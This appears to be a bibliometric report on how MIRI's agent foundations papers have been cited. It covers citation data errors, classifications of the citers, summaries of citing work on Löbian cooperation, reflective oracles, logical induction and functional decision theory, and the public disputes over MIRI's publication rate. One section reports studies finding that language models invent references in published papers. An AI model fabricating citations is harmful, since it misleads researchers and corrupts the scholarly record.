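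The smallest citation count is also the best documented. Cambridge University Press, which publishes *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*, listed 3 citations of Critch's article in April 2024, five years after it appeared online. The publisher takes its counts from Crossref, so the figure omits citations that appear only in arXiv preprints. It also omits citations of Critch's earlier preprint. The result has therefore been cited at least three times, and possibly far more.

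These figures can't give a median for the core list or the share of citations held by its top three works. A median for 42 works requires all 42 citation counts, including the zeros, which some sites leave out. Rankless, a website that ranks institutions and researchers using OpenAlex, started with 284 million publications from the database's snapshot of 30 June 2026. According to its *Data release* (2026), Rankless then removed every publication that no indexed work had cited, which left 103 million. The median publication in the original set therefore had no citations, but every publication still on the site has at least one, apart from a few thousand that authors restored. Taking the core list's figures from a site like this would omit the uncited reports and make the median too high.

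Summary sites publish totals for authors, which give a little information about how citations are distributed. In June 2026, SciSpace, a website with profiles of researchers and institutions, credited Nate Soares with 15 papers, 212 citations and an h-index of 8. An h-index of 8 means that eight of his papers have at least eight citations each, but he doesn't have nine with at least nine each. His median paper is the eighth most cited, so it has at least 8 citations. It can't have more than 26, because the top eight papers would then have more than 212 in total. By similar reasoning, his top three papers hold between 28% and 81% of his citations, which is too wide a range to be much use.

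Scott Garrabrant's profile had 25 papers, 194 citations and an h-index of 9, so his median paper has at most 9 citations. Eliezer Yudkowsky's had 759 citations across 8 papers, or about 95 per paper, compared with 14 for Soares. The profiles cover everything a person has written, and much of Yudkowsky's total probably comes from older essays on AI risk and ethics, so it doesn't show that his decision theory is widely cited. Adding the profiles together would be even more misleading, because it would count the logical induction paper five times, once for each author.

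The citation counts on the profiles also don't match the other figures well. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote "Logical Induction", had 21 total citations on SciSpace, fewer than the 35 that the summary page gives for the preprint alone. Either SciSpace has found fewer citations of the preprint, or it hasn't linked the preprint to his profile. Both sites are summary sites, and no conclusion here should depend on either number.

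Citation counts for the boundary works are missing, and including them could change the total more than anything else. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote "Safely Interruptible Agents" and the paper on inferring preferences, had 1,003 citations on SciSpace, more than Soares, Garrabrant and Critch combined. But his profile has 53 papers on many subjects, so the total doesn't show how many of the citations belong to the boundary works.

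### Are reviewed versions cited more?

Logical induction is the only result in the table with citation figures for both a preprint and a reviewed version, and the preprint appears to have about four times as many citations. The figures come from different sources, so the comparison is poor, but it is plausible that the preprint is cited more. It came out ten months earlier, and its title is the name everyone uses for the result. A researcher who needs one of the full proofs also has little reason to cite the shorter reviewed version.

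For the other results, the reverse could easily be true. Philosophers writing about FDT may well prefer to cite *The Journal of Philosophy* over a preprint. Authors who first read the preprint may also switch to the journal version once it exists, because editors often ask for the published reference. A fair test would take each work with two versions, use the same index for both, and count only citations from the years when both were available. That test would still only compare two versions of the same work. It wouldn't show that passing review causes more citations, since authors probably send their better results to journals.

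Journals do cite work that never passed review. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* reports a rise in journal citations to preprints that have no "curated" version, such as a journal article. About 63% of the preprints it found in OpenAlex had a curated version. Preprints such as "Functional Decision Theory" and "Embedded Agency" can therefore be cited in journals, though their citation counts depend heavily on whether an index follows references to arXiv.

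### Errors in citation data

Author names complicate citation counts even in a field this small. dblp lists one of MIRI's most productive authors as Benja Fallenstein on a 2015 paper and Benya Fallenstein on the grain of truth paper. SciSpace treats the two spellings as two people, one with 9 papers and 93 citations and the other with 4 papers and 56 citations. Anyone who finds only the first profile misses more than a third of the citations. Databases can also combine different people with the same name. In July 2024, dblp's page for Jessica Taylor listed her papers on quantilizers and reflective oracles alongside a 2021 paper about historical tours using augmented-reality headsets, which looks like someone else's work.

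Searching by institution is riskier. An organisation called Machine Intelligence Research Labs has nothing to do with MIRI and mostly studies optimisation algorithms. Rankless' *Machine Intelligence Research Labs* lists 409 papers and 11,400 citations for it. COKI's *Machine Intelligence Research Labs*, from a project that tracks open access to research, lists 805 publications and 22,000 citations. Even the lower citation count is more than 50 times Soares's total on SciSpace, so a search for "Machine Intelligence Research" that picked up both organisations would mostly count the wrong one.

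Indexes also revise old records, so a citation count can change without any new citations. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAlex corrected the records of 44 million works that it had assigned to the wrong online archive, according to its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026). It also filled in 23.9 million missing affiliations, which restored the link to an institution for about 20 million works. A search for MIRI's papers in OpenAlex might therefore give different results in March and July of that year. In August 2026, Rankless published two releases two days apart, both built from the same OpenAlex snapshot, and the second contained 7 million more works. Counts from sites like these need to be reported with the release as well as the date.

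Merging versions can also create errors. If an index combines Critch's 2016 preprint with the 2019 article and keeps the later date, the article will seem to have citations from before it was published. *Assessing the Reliability of Longitudinal Bibliometric Rankings under Incomplete Citation Histories* (2026) found 38 possible date inconsistencies, including some of this kind, and treated them as warnings because early online publication could explain them. The study did not change the publication years, which seems right for agent foundations too, because citations that seem too early suggest that an index has merged two versions, and changing the dates would hide this. The study also warns that wrong merges and missed duplicates can change the number of works in a dataset and their ranking. On a list of 42 works, a few such mistakes could change the median.

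Some citation errors start with the publisher. *Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals* (2025) reports citations attached to the wrong articles in journals that have no print edition. None of the 11 archival papers on the core list appeared in one of these journals, so this fault should not affect their counts. But an index that relies on publishers' data can copy such mistakes, and a second index that uses the same data will seem to confirm them.

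The newest source of error is language models, which sometimes invent references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv and three other collections, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 were to works that don't exist. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers in a separate study in *The Lancet*. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two studies and reports that the share of papers with an invented reference in the *Lancet* study rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

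Computer science has the same problem. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers had at least one invented reference, and half of those papers came from one conference, EMNLP 2025. Denny, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found 3 invented references at the main conference on computing education in 2025 and 17 in 2026, spread across 2.3% of the 2026 papers. All these papers had passed peer review, so reviewers evidently don't check every reference.

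An invented reference doesn't necessarily add to anyone's citation count. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that don't exist from references to real papers with wrong details, such as the authors, title or year. A reference to a nonexistent paper usually matches nothing, although an index may create a record for it. When the details of a real paper are wrong, that paper can lose the citation, or the citation can go to another paper. The study cites an analysis by Ansari of 100 faulty references in NeurIPS 2025 papers, which classed 66 as complete fabrications. The other 34 had some connection to a real work.

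A model can also mix up the versions of a real paper. It might cite "Logical Induction" by its 2016 title but give TARK 2017 as the venue, and different indexes could then assign the citation to different records. This doesn't affect the total if the count has already merged all the versions.

For agent foundations, invented references are still a minor problem compared with split records. The *Lancet* study found about one invented reference in every 31,000 among the 125.6 million it covered. The real rate is probably higher and has clearly risen since 2023. But even if one reference in 500 were invented and an index wrongly matched every one of them to a real paper, a result with 44 citations would have, on average, fewer than 0.1 false citations. Overlooking the TARK paper could miss as many as nine real citations.

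## Who the outside citers are and what they use the work for

A citation total doesn't show who cited a work or why. To find out, someone has to read the citing works and label each citation by the citer's relation to the cited authors and by how the citer uses the result.

Citation software is of limited help in showing how citers use the work. The tool scite copies the passage around each citation and labels it as supporting, contrasting or mentioning the cited work. It has labelled all 16 statements it has collected about the TARK paper on logical induction as "mentioning". These labels suit experimental science, where a later study can confirm or contradict a finding. Theorems are not confirmed by replication, so scite would probably apply the label "mentioning" whether a paper generalises logical induction or only names it in a list.

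One passage about ontologies appears several times among the statements that scite displays. If the repeats come from several drafts of one paper, fewer than nine separate works cite the TARK paper.

Another of the passages comes from *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (2021), which proposes a market in mathematical proofs. The paper explains how a logical inductor's market maker sets prices so that traders' demand is about zero, and quotes the remark that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". Its own market works differently, so the citation is background. The paper labels the reference GBCST16, which fits the 2016 preprint better than the 2017 TARK paper. If the paper is citing the preprint, scite has credited the citation to the wrong version, and some of the TARK paper's nine citations may already be included in the preprint's 35. That would put the merged total nearer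 to 35 than to 44.

### Sorting the citers

Self-citations are the easiest cases to settle, as long as the count treats all versions of a result as one work. The philosopher Ben Levinstein co-wrote one paper on FDT, so his later citations of FDT are self-citations, even if he cites the preprint by Yudkowsky and Soares. If he cites logical induction, which he did not work on, he counts as an outside citer unless an AI safety organisation employs or funds him.

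Professors with safety funding are harder to classify. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) give Carnegie Mellon University as their affiliation and thank the Cooperative AI Foundation and Polaris Ventures for support. Levine lists the Cooperative AI Foundation among the grantmakers that fund AI safety, so the paper's citations count as community citations by the definition used here. But Conitzer was an established game theorist well before that foundation existed, and he would have had reason to read about program cooperation anyway. It's best to record employer and funder separately, so that anyone who disagrees can regroup the citations. In the sample below, reclassifying this paper would raise the number of outside citations from eight to ten.

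A job change can also affect how a citation is classified. Evan Hubinger went from MIRI to Anthropic, where he works on alignment. A citation from him to a former colleague's theorem is still a community citation, because a company's safety team counts as an AI safety organisation even though the company as a whole doesn't. If a former MIRI researcher on a product team cited the same theorem, that would be an outside citation, but it would deserve a note because a former colleague is hardly an independent reader.

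Whether a citer counts as outside depends on the job they had when the citing work came out. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) cites seven works by MIRI researchers and their co-authors. Jan Leike, one of its authors, wrote the grain of truth paper with two MIRI researchers the following year, but that doesn't make his 2015 citations self-citations.

Finally, some citers have no visible tie to AI safety and count as outside by default. Papers don't always name their funders, so this group is the least certain of the three and probably a little too large.

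### Sorting the uses

The second label applies to each citation separately, even within the same paper. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite "Cheating Death in Damascus" as a passing mention, in a list of alternatives to the two standard decision theories. They cite Löbian cooperation as background, describing it as a more robust way for programs to cooperate than checking for identical code. They also cite "Embedded Agency" when they object that program games leave the reasoning to the programs' designers and don't explain how an agent itself should reason.

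The sample contains 20 citations of four results. They come from 18 works, because Levine's survey and Conitzer and Oesterheld's paper each cite two of the results. A citation is included only if the citing passage or the work's main argument shows how the work uses the result.

| Use | What the citing authors do | Citations in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Passing mention | Name the result without describing it | 1 |
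| Background | Describe it, or compare it with their own work | 7 |
| Use of the result | Take it as given and apply it to something else | 3 |
| Extension | Generalise it, refine it or take it apart | 7 |
| Criticism | Dispute it or correct a mistake | 2 |

The last three uses are substantive.

| Result | Citations | Self | Community | Outside | Substantive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
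| Functional decision theory | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Reflective oracles | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Löbian cooperation | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

Twelve of the 20 citations are substantive, but the sample favors substantive citations. Seven of the 18 citing works are also on the second list of recent agent foundations papers, where they were included because they build on the older results. Without them, five of the remaining 13 citations are substantive. The search also relied mainly on arXiv and on the names of the results, so it was more likely to find a paper that discusses FairBot for three pages than one that cites it in a footnote. Passing mentions are almost certainly much more common than one in 20. The sample shows what kinds of use exist, but its percentages don't generalize to all citations of these results.

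### Löbian cooperation

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell studied CupodBot, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other if their proof searches can go far enough, which is surprising because neither seems to have any way of proving that the other will defect. The proof uses Critch's version of Löb's theorem, by the same argument that shows two FairBots cooperate. This is a self-citation, but the paper uses the theorem to prove a result rather than just mentioning it.

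Critch, Dennis and Russell left open what happens when CupodBot meets DupocBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, by Colomban Duclaux and five colleagues, proves that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and CupodBot is the same program with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. In the paper's proof system, making that swap throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. One program's search therefore succeeds exactly when the other's does, so the two make opposite choices. DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates, because it would need a proof that CupodBot cooperates too, and the system proves only true statements.

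This holds however long the programs are allowed to search and doesn't need Löb's theorem, but it depends on a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. Critch, Dennis and Russell had not specified a proof system, so strictly speaking the answer is for the one Duclaux and colleagues chose. They also settled other problems from the 2022 paper and refuted one of its examples.

Some pairings are still undecided. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CupodBot. It always cooperates with DupocBot, because its search for a proof that DupocBot is CupodBot must fail. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove that this search fails, using a proof within the same length limit as the search. Nobody knows whether it finds one. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a short proof would settle an open question in logic, about how long a proof must be for a proof system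 to show that it contains no short contradictions.

Duclaux and colleagues then treated the choice among eight programs as a game in its own right. Mutual cooperation was worth 2 to each player, mutual defection 0, and a lone defector got 3 while the other player lost 1. The game has equilibria with full, partial and no cooperation. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players choose it with a probability of at least 1/9. They also simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread, starting from random mixtures. Every population they tried reached full cooperation when they assumed that DupocBot fails to find the proof in two undecided pairings. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% did.

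All six of these researchers have posts at universities or research institutes, but five also list EuroSafeAI, an AI safety organisation in Zürich, as an affiliation. Their citation therefore counts as a community citation, and it is the most substantial one in the sample.

The most consequential criticism came from an AI model. Levine was using OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol to check a large collection of AI-generated open problems when the model found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on 28 July 2026, seven years after *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* put the article online. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version of the theorem in Lean, for a specially built proof calculus.

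The journal's referees missed the gap, so their approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. The main applications still hold. Duclaux and colleagues' Lean proofs show, among other things, that two DupocBots cooperate and two CupodBots defect if the search limit is large enough. No one yet knows how large it must be, and Levine lists finding an explicit number for one particular proof system as an open problem. He counts as an outside citer because his acknowledgments name no funder, though his survey is openly meant to recruit mathematicians to AI safety.

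A rival approach uses simulation instead of proofs. Oesterheld's "ε-grounded" FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but at every level there is a 1% chance that the chain stops with "cooperate". The chain eventually stops, and each level copies that answer, so both programs cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe this as even simpler than the proof-based programs. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that the two kinds of program also cooperate with each other, so players don't have to agree on a method beforehand. The paper extends the original result by Barasz and colleagues, and it counts as another community citation because of Oesterheld's funding.

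FairBot also appears in research on multi-agent AI. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses Löb's theorem to show that FairBot cooperates with itself, which is a textbook version of the 2014 argument. This suggests that the idea has spread, but the paper isn't in the sample because neither a familiar program name nor a familiar title proves a citation.

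The sixth citation comes from epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, mentions as background that programs for which Löb's theorem holds can cooperate. The paper draws mainly on MIRI's other work with the theorem, which treats it as an obstacle to agents trusting their own reasoning.

Ahrenbach argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief run into this obstacle too. In the usual logic of belief, an agent never believes a contradiction, so the statement "if the agent believes a contradiction, then the contradiction is true" holds because its first half is always false. The agent also believes everything the logic proves, including that statement. But if the agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, Löb's theorem applies to belief too, so whenever the agent believes "if the agent believes P, then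 P is true", it believes P. The agent therefore believes a contradiction, and the logic is inconsistent.

Ahrenbach proposes two weaker logics that avoid this. Defenders of the standard logics can reply that their formal languages have no self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach answers that people understand such sentences, and that game theorists already rely on one when they define common knowledge as something everyone knows, including this very fact. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it isn't entirely new, since Richard Montague proved a closely related result about knowledge in 1963. The preprint still has its journal template's placeholders for a second author and an acceptance date. It does use agent foundations in another field, but that field has not yet accepted this use.

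### Reflective oracles

All four citations in this group are substantive, which makes sense for a device that has no purpose except to prove things with.

The earliest is *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), which shares two authors with the original paper by Fallenstein and colleagues. Leike repeated its results in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The closing discussions are nearly identical in wording, so the paper and the thesis chapter are counted once in the sample, as versions of the same work. The thesis adds a warning that the theorem does not guarantee cooperation. The players in this theory eventually settle near a Nash equilibrium, but in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, "always defect" is also an equilibrium.

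Two papers from 2025 apply reflective oracles to a single agent that predicts its own behaviour. Self-AIXI is a variant of AIXI that learns to predict its own future actions as well as its environment. The theorems about it require the agent's list of hypotheses about itself to include the policy it follows. But that policy depends on the agent's predictions, which depend on the list. This is the grain of truth problem again, with the agent's later self in place of the opponent.

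*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* solves this with a reflective oracle, as an addition to its main result about games. Jessica Taylor co-wrote both this paper and the original one, so the citation is a self-citation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* solves the same problem and credits the other paper with a similar result. Self-AIXI can predict itself but still treats itself as separate from its environment, so the paper also adds a variant of the oracle, the "reflective universal inductor", for agents that lack this separation. Most of its authors work at Google outside the company's safety teams, and the paper is the strongest case in the sample of outside researchers building on an agent foundations result.

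In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) uses the oracle to answer a question about prediction, unrelated to games. Suppose that in an endless sequence of bits, every second bit repeats the one before it, and the other bits follow no pattern a computer could produce. A good predictor should learn the predictable half, but earlier researchers had shown that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to do so.

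Kusum's proof compares the ideal predictor, ξ, with a specially made rival, ν. At every second position, ν predicts a repeat with certainty. Everywhere else it copies ξ's own forecasts. In ordinary Solomonoff induction a rival like this needn't be among the hypotheses that ξ considers, because ξ's forecasts are harder to compute than the hypotheses are. With a reflective oracle it always is among them. An ideal predictor can do only so much worse than any hypothesis it considers, and for every length n this gives

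Σ log [ν(xₜ | earlier bits) / ξ(xₜ | earlier bits)] ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where the sum runs over the first n bits, K is the length of the shortest program that turns ξ's forecasts into ν's, and C is a constant. At the unpredictable positions ν and ξ agree, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. At the other positions ν gives the correct bit a probability of 1, so each term is −log of the probability that ξ gave it. These terms are never negative, and their total stays below a fixed limit however long the sequence runs. They must therefore shrink towards zero, which means that ξ becomes practically certain of every repeated bit.

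Kusum extends this to models that give only lower and upper limits on the probability of the next bit. The work was a project for PIBBSS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, so the citation comes from inside the community.

### Logical induction

By contrast, five of the six citations of logical induction are background. The sixth is by Oesterheld and colleagues, who extended the idea from beliefs to choices. Besides the theory of betting and testing hypotheses, they proved a "folk theorem", which describes the strategies that several agents choosing in this way can end up with when they play against each other. One co-author, Abram Demski, worked at MIRI, so this is a community citation.

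One of the background citations comes from *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which looks at the related problem of how a prediction market could trade in statements that no finite inspection can prove or refute. One such statement is that an infinite grid of black and white squares has at least one column that is black all the way down. A normal prediction market can't settle a bet on this, because somebody has to check the answer at some point and pay the winners.

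Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, cite logical induction in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) to explain how their approach differs. A logical inductor gives more weight to algorithms that have predicted well so far, whereas the researchers want each estimate to follow from an argument about the particular quantity. One of them, Paul Christiano, co-wrote the reflective oracles paper but not "Logical Induction", so this is not a self-citation, though citing the oracles paper would have been.

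Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is a self-citation. In it, they praise logical inductors for distinguishing uncertainty about a calculation from randomness, and suggest improving them to make progress on bounded rationality. Levine introduces logical inductors to mathematicians as a possible tool for a program that has to guess what another program will do before it has found a proof. The last of the six is the proposal, found through scite, for a market in proofs.

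A missing citation may be more informative than any of these. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel ask whether a computer could assign sensible probabilities to the statements of arithmetic. No computable function gives every theorem a probability of 1 and also adds the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements correctly. At best, a procedure can give answers that eventually approach the right values, without indicating how close they are at any given time. Mercier and his co-authors conclude that they are "still unsure" how to define a computable function that learns logically, and they suggest dropping the requirement that it know every theorem from the start.

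Logical induction is a computable method that does without that demand. Its prices can be incoherent on any given day and become coherent only in the limit, so it doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem. Mercier and his co-authors might well be dissatisfied with it, because its guarantees hold only in the long run and they regard such guarantees as close to useless. But they neither adopt nor reject it, and it isn't among their 24 references, which range from a 1950 book by Carnap to a 2026 article. The logical induction paper had appeared nine years earlier at a conference for exactly this kind of question, so it evidently isn't yet standard reading for people who work on such questions.

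### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020), who has no visible tie to MIRI, takes FDT as given and has it compete with the two standard theories in an evolutionary setting. FDT does well there and on several classic problems from game theory. Topper argues that it could apply to people as well as to machines. The results can't settle the philosophical dispute, because defenders of causal decision theory don't accept earnings as the test of rationality.

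The other outside citation, *When to take one box, when to take two*, remarks that one-boxers' winnings count against FDT as much as against causal decision theory. On the community side, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* splits FDT into two separate ideas. Tom Everitt, one of its authors, works on safety at Google DeepMind. The fourth citation is a passing mention by Conitzer and Oesterheld, who complain that the philosophical literature on decision theory, including FDT, gives little guidance on how to build an agent that follows a given theory.

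*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) takes the story of Death in Damascus from a paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper that first appeared in 1978. Despite its title, it is not a reply to the article by Levinstein and Soares, who do not appear among its 27 references. A careless count based on a search for "Death in Damascus" would add Khan's paper to FDT's total.

Khan asks whether evidential and causal decision theory can be made to agree. Simon Huttegger had proposed that they agree once an agent thinks for long enough. As the agent gets to know its own beliefs and desires, its choice stops being evidence about anything else, so the two theories recommend the same act. Huttegger's proposal works for Newcomb's problem. Khan tests it on a traveller for whom survival has a utility of 10 and fleeing to Aleppo lowers utility by 1. One sophisticated version of causal decision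 theory recommends fleeing with a probability of 0.474. Under the most natural version of Huttegger's process, a traveller who follows evidential decision theory ends up either definitely staying or definitely fleeing, depending on the beliefs the process started from. The process would reach 0.474 only if it unfolded at exactly the right speed and along the right path.

The omission is understandable, because a paper about reconciling two theories has little need for a third. But three years earlier, Levinstein and Soares had used the same story in one of the most prominent philosophy journals to argue that both theories are wrong. Evidently, a specialist could write a whole paper on the problem without answering them. The sample contains no journal article that replies to them, though it came mostly from arXiv and not from a search of philosophy journals.

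### Uptake by discipline

Fifteen of the 18 works are mainly in computer science or mathematics, and logic, philosophy and economics have one each. Part of this imbalance comes from searching arXiv, where philosophers and economists post much less. The fields also differ in how they use agent foundations research, which is harder to attribute to the search.

Computer scientists mostly take a definition and prove something with it. They can use a reflective oracle without deciding whether it is the right idealisation of an agent, just as Duclaux and colleagues can work out what DupocBot does without recommending its use. They have less to do with logical induction, because its algorithm is far too slow to use and the original paper already proved many of its properties, so later authors tend to describe it without building on it.

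Logicians find the work on Löb's theorem more useful than anything else in the sample. Duclaux and colleagues' paper is as much logic as computer science. Its undecided pairings depend on a question about the lengths of consistency proofs that goes back to work by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák in the 1970s and 1980s. Duclaux and colleagues contributed a new reason to study that question.

Philosophers can't borrow FDT in the same way, because using it means accepting a disputed view about what rational choice is. They can argue against it or ignore it. One paper in the sample argues against it, while Khan's, for example, ignores it. Schwarz's blog post is the most detailed criticism by a philosopher, but most indexes would miss it.

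Evidence of outside use is weakest in economics. Topper's paper is in arXiv's theoretical economics section, but that only shows where the author filed it. No paper from an economics journal in this sample cites the work on program cooperation, although that work draws on economics. Barasz and colleagues cite articles from *Theory and Decision* and the *International Journal of Game Theory*, and Moshe Tennenholtz published the basic idea of a program equilibrium in *Games and Economic Behavior*.

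## Comparing the output with that of other research groups

The core list has 11 archival papers from seven years, which could be a lot or very little, depending on how many people did the research and how much similar groups publish. MIRI's critics and defenders have argued about this in public since 2014, mostly without working out the numbers.

### The 2014 dispute

The blogger Scott Alexander's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) recounts an argument that began on Tumblr. A user called su3su2u1, who had a PhD in physics and worked in machine learning, had dismissed MIRI as mainly a producer of fan fiction and blog posts. Alexander pointed to the publication list on MIRI's website. su3su2u1 went through it and counted 6 peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in MIRI's entire existence. su3su2u1 wrote that most people who finish a physics PhD individually publish that many papers in about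 half the time.

su3su2u1 found the papers on Löb's theorem interesting and probably correct, but complained that nobody had peer reviewed them. This was nearly right. A workshop and the AGI conference had each accepted one that year, but the first journal article, Critch's, came out in 2019. A MIRI employee told Alexander that Paul Christiano was preparing a publishable version of another result, on truth in probabilistic logic. Twelve years later, MIRI still lists that paper as a draft.

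Citations mattered more to su3su2u1 than the number of papers. MIRI wanted AI researchers to take up its ideas, and citations show directly which researchers have done so, whereas praise from Stephen Hawking or Elon Musk does not. su3su2u1 saw almost no academic interest in MIRI's work, apart from MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute citing each other. One of su3su2u1's physics papers had more citations than all of MIRI's peer-reviewed journal papers combined.

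Alexander and two others, including the MIRI employee, replied that MIRI had only recently turned to mathematics, that few journals wanted its earlier research on AI strategy, and that it lacked people who could turn results into papers. Alexander thought MIRI's small circle of citers was normal for a specialty. He was studying a psychiatric questionnaire, and the three or four teams who worked on it mostly cited one another. Some of MIRI's supporters went further and argued that ordinary research groups publish more because they aim for papers instead of progress.

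su3su2u1 didn't accept the first reply, because MIRI had called itself a research institute long before 2013. But the change of direction does matter here. By the end of 2014 the core list had one archival paper and one workshop paper, so su3su2u1's 19 items were nearly all about other subjects. As a judgement on agent foundations, the criticism came too early. Alexander ended by noting some agreement that MIRI had done a poor job of getting published and cited in journals. The two sides still disagreed about whether this was a fair test of a small organisation in a new field.

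### The 2018 dispute

By 2018 MIRI had been doing mathematics for five years, so its defenders could no longer say it had only just started. In *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy* (2018), a philosopher of science writing as Dunja objected to a $3.75 million grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite its own "strong reservations" about the research. It based the larger grant mostly on one anonymous expert's view of logical induction. Dunja pointed out that the new grant was more than twice the size of a European Research Council starting grant, one of the most prestigious awards for researchers in Europe. Yet no journal had published "Logical Induction", and MIRI's website showed no journal article since 2015. Dunja wanted a panel of experts to judge such projects, partly on the applicants' publication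 records.

Gregory Lewis replied in the comments that computer scientists value conference papers more than journal articles. He named two papers at UAI 2016, which he understood to be a top conference, and the logical induction paper at TARK, which he called respectable but not top. Lewis had also drafted a study of MIRI's publications. He recalled from a very broad comparison that Norwegian computer scientists produced about 0.5 to 1 paper per person per year, and that MIRI seemed about on par if one counted peer-reviewed technical work. He said the draft was two years out of date, and disclosed that he donated to MIRI and benefited from Open Philanthropy's funding.

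Others thought that counting publications was the wrong test. One commenter, Jan, argued that MIRI existed partly to free researchers from the pressure to publish. For a project that will probably fail but could matter enormously, he would ask a trusted expert whether the effort looked sensible, whether the people were good and whether they were making progress, even if that meant finding out what doesn't work. Another, Benito, argued that the field had not yet agreed on its questions, so no established group of experts could sit on Dunja's panel. A third commenter argued more narrowly that, because Open Philanthropy was also funding other AI safety groups, a thin record at MIRI could count against the grant only if some unfunded group would have used the money better, and Dunja hadn't named one.

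Dunja conceded some points, and the post now carries a correction saying that MIRI had five conference papers from 2016, though Dunja suspected that some were really technical reports. The five were probably the papers that MIRI lists under 2016 as "presented at" a meeting: the two at UAI and three at an AAAI workshop. Dunja also agreed that conference papers are often more important than journal articles in AI, if the conference is prestigious and publishes them. Dunja had not known about the TARK paper and said that a peer-reviewed version "would indeed be something".

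Dunja still thought that a few papers in two or three years was poor for such a well-funded group. Dunja accepted that the number of papers is not the best measure and would have settled for a single publication with a decent impact, even in a new field. When Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, he was far too confident, and many geologists rejected the idea too quickly. They could have seen that it was worth pursuing, because there were clear ways to investigate it. Dunja therefore asked what standard Open Philanthropy had used in place of publications, and nobody in the discussion gave one that an outsider could check.

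Neither side tested Lewis's estimate. Dunja advised people to compare MIRI with similarly sized groups that had won prestigious grants, but gave no figures for them.

### Papers per person-year

MIRI's annual reviews contain enough information to redo the calculation for 2014 to 2016. *2014 review* (MIRI, 2015) and *2015 in review* (Bourgon, 2016) give the month each researcher joined, and *2016 in review* (MIRI, 2017) adds one assistant fellow. Soares moved out of research when he became executive director, at the start of June 2015 according to his *I am Nate Soares AMA*. The table counts each researcher from the start of the month they joined.

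| Year | Full-time researchers | Person-years | Core conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Yudkowsky; Fallenstein and Soares from April | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2015 | Yudkowsky and Fallenstein; Soares until May; LaVictoire from March, Taylor from August, Critch from September, Garrabrant from December | 4.1 | 4 |
| 2016 | Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch and Garrabrant; Carey from September | 6.3 | 2 |
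| Total | | 12.9 | 7 |

Seven papers in 12.9 person-years is 0.54 per person-year under whole counting, which gives MIRI full credit for every paper. Fractional counting divides each paper equally among its authors and credits a group only with its members' shares. For example, the grain of truth paper had three authors. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists Jan Leike as its own research associate and the other two as MIRI's, so MIRI gets two-thirds of a paper. The paper on the Benford test had six authors, of whom only Garrabrant was a full-time MIRI researcher, so it adds one-sixth. Counted this way, the seven papers total 5.0, or 0.39 per person-year.

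The number of researchers is uncertain too. In 2015 MIRI began paying research associates, who were based at other institutions but spent "significant amounts of time" on its projects. Bourgon names six besides Garrabrant, two of whom co-wrote papers on this list. Soares also kept writing papers after he became director. Counting the six associates as quarter-time researchers from September 2015 and Soares as a half-time researcher shows how much the result could change, though these shares are guesses.

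| Who counts as MIRI | Person-years | Papers per person-year, whole | Papers per person-year, fractional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time researchers | 12.9 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| The same, plus associates and Soares part-time | 15.7 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

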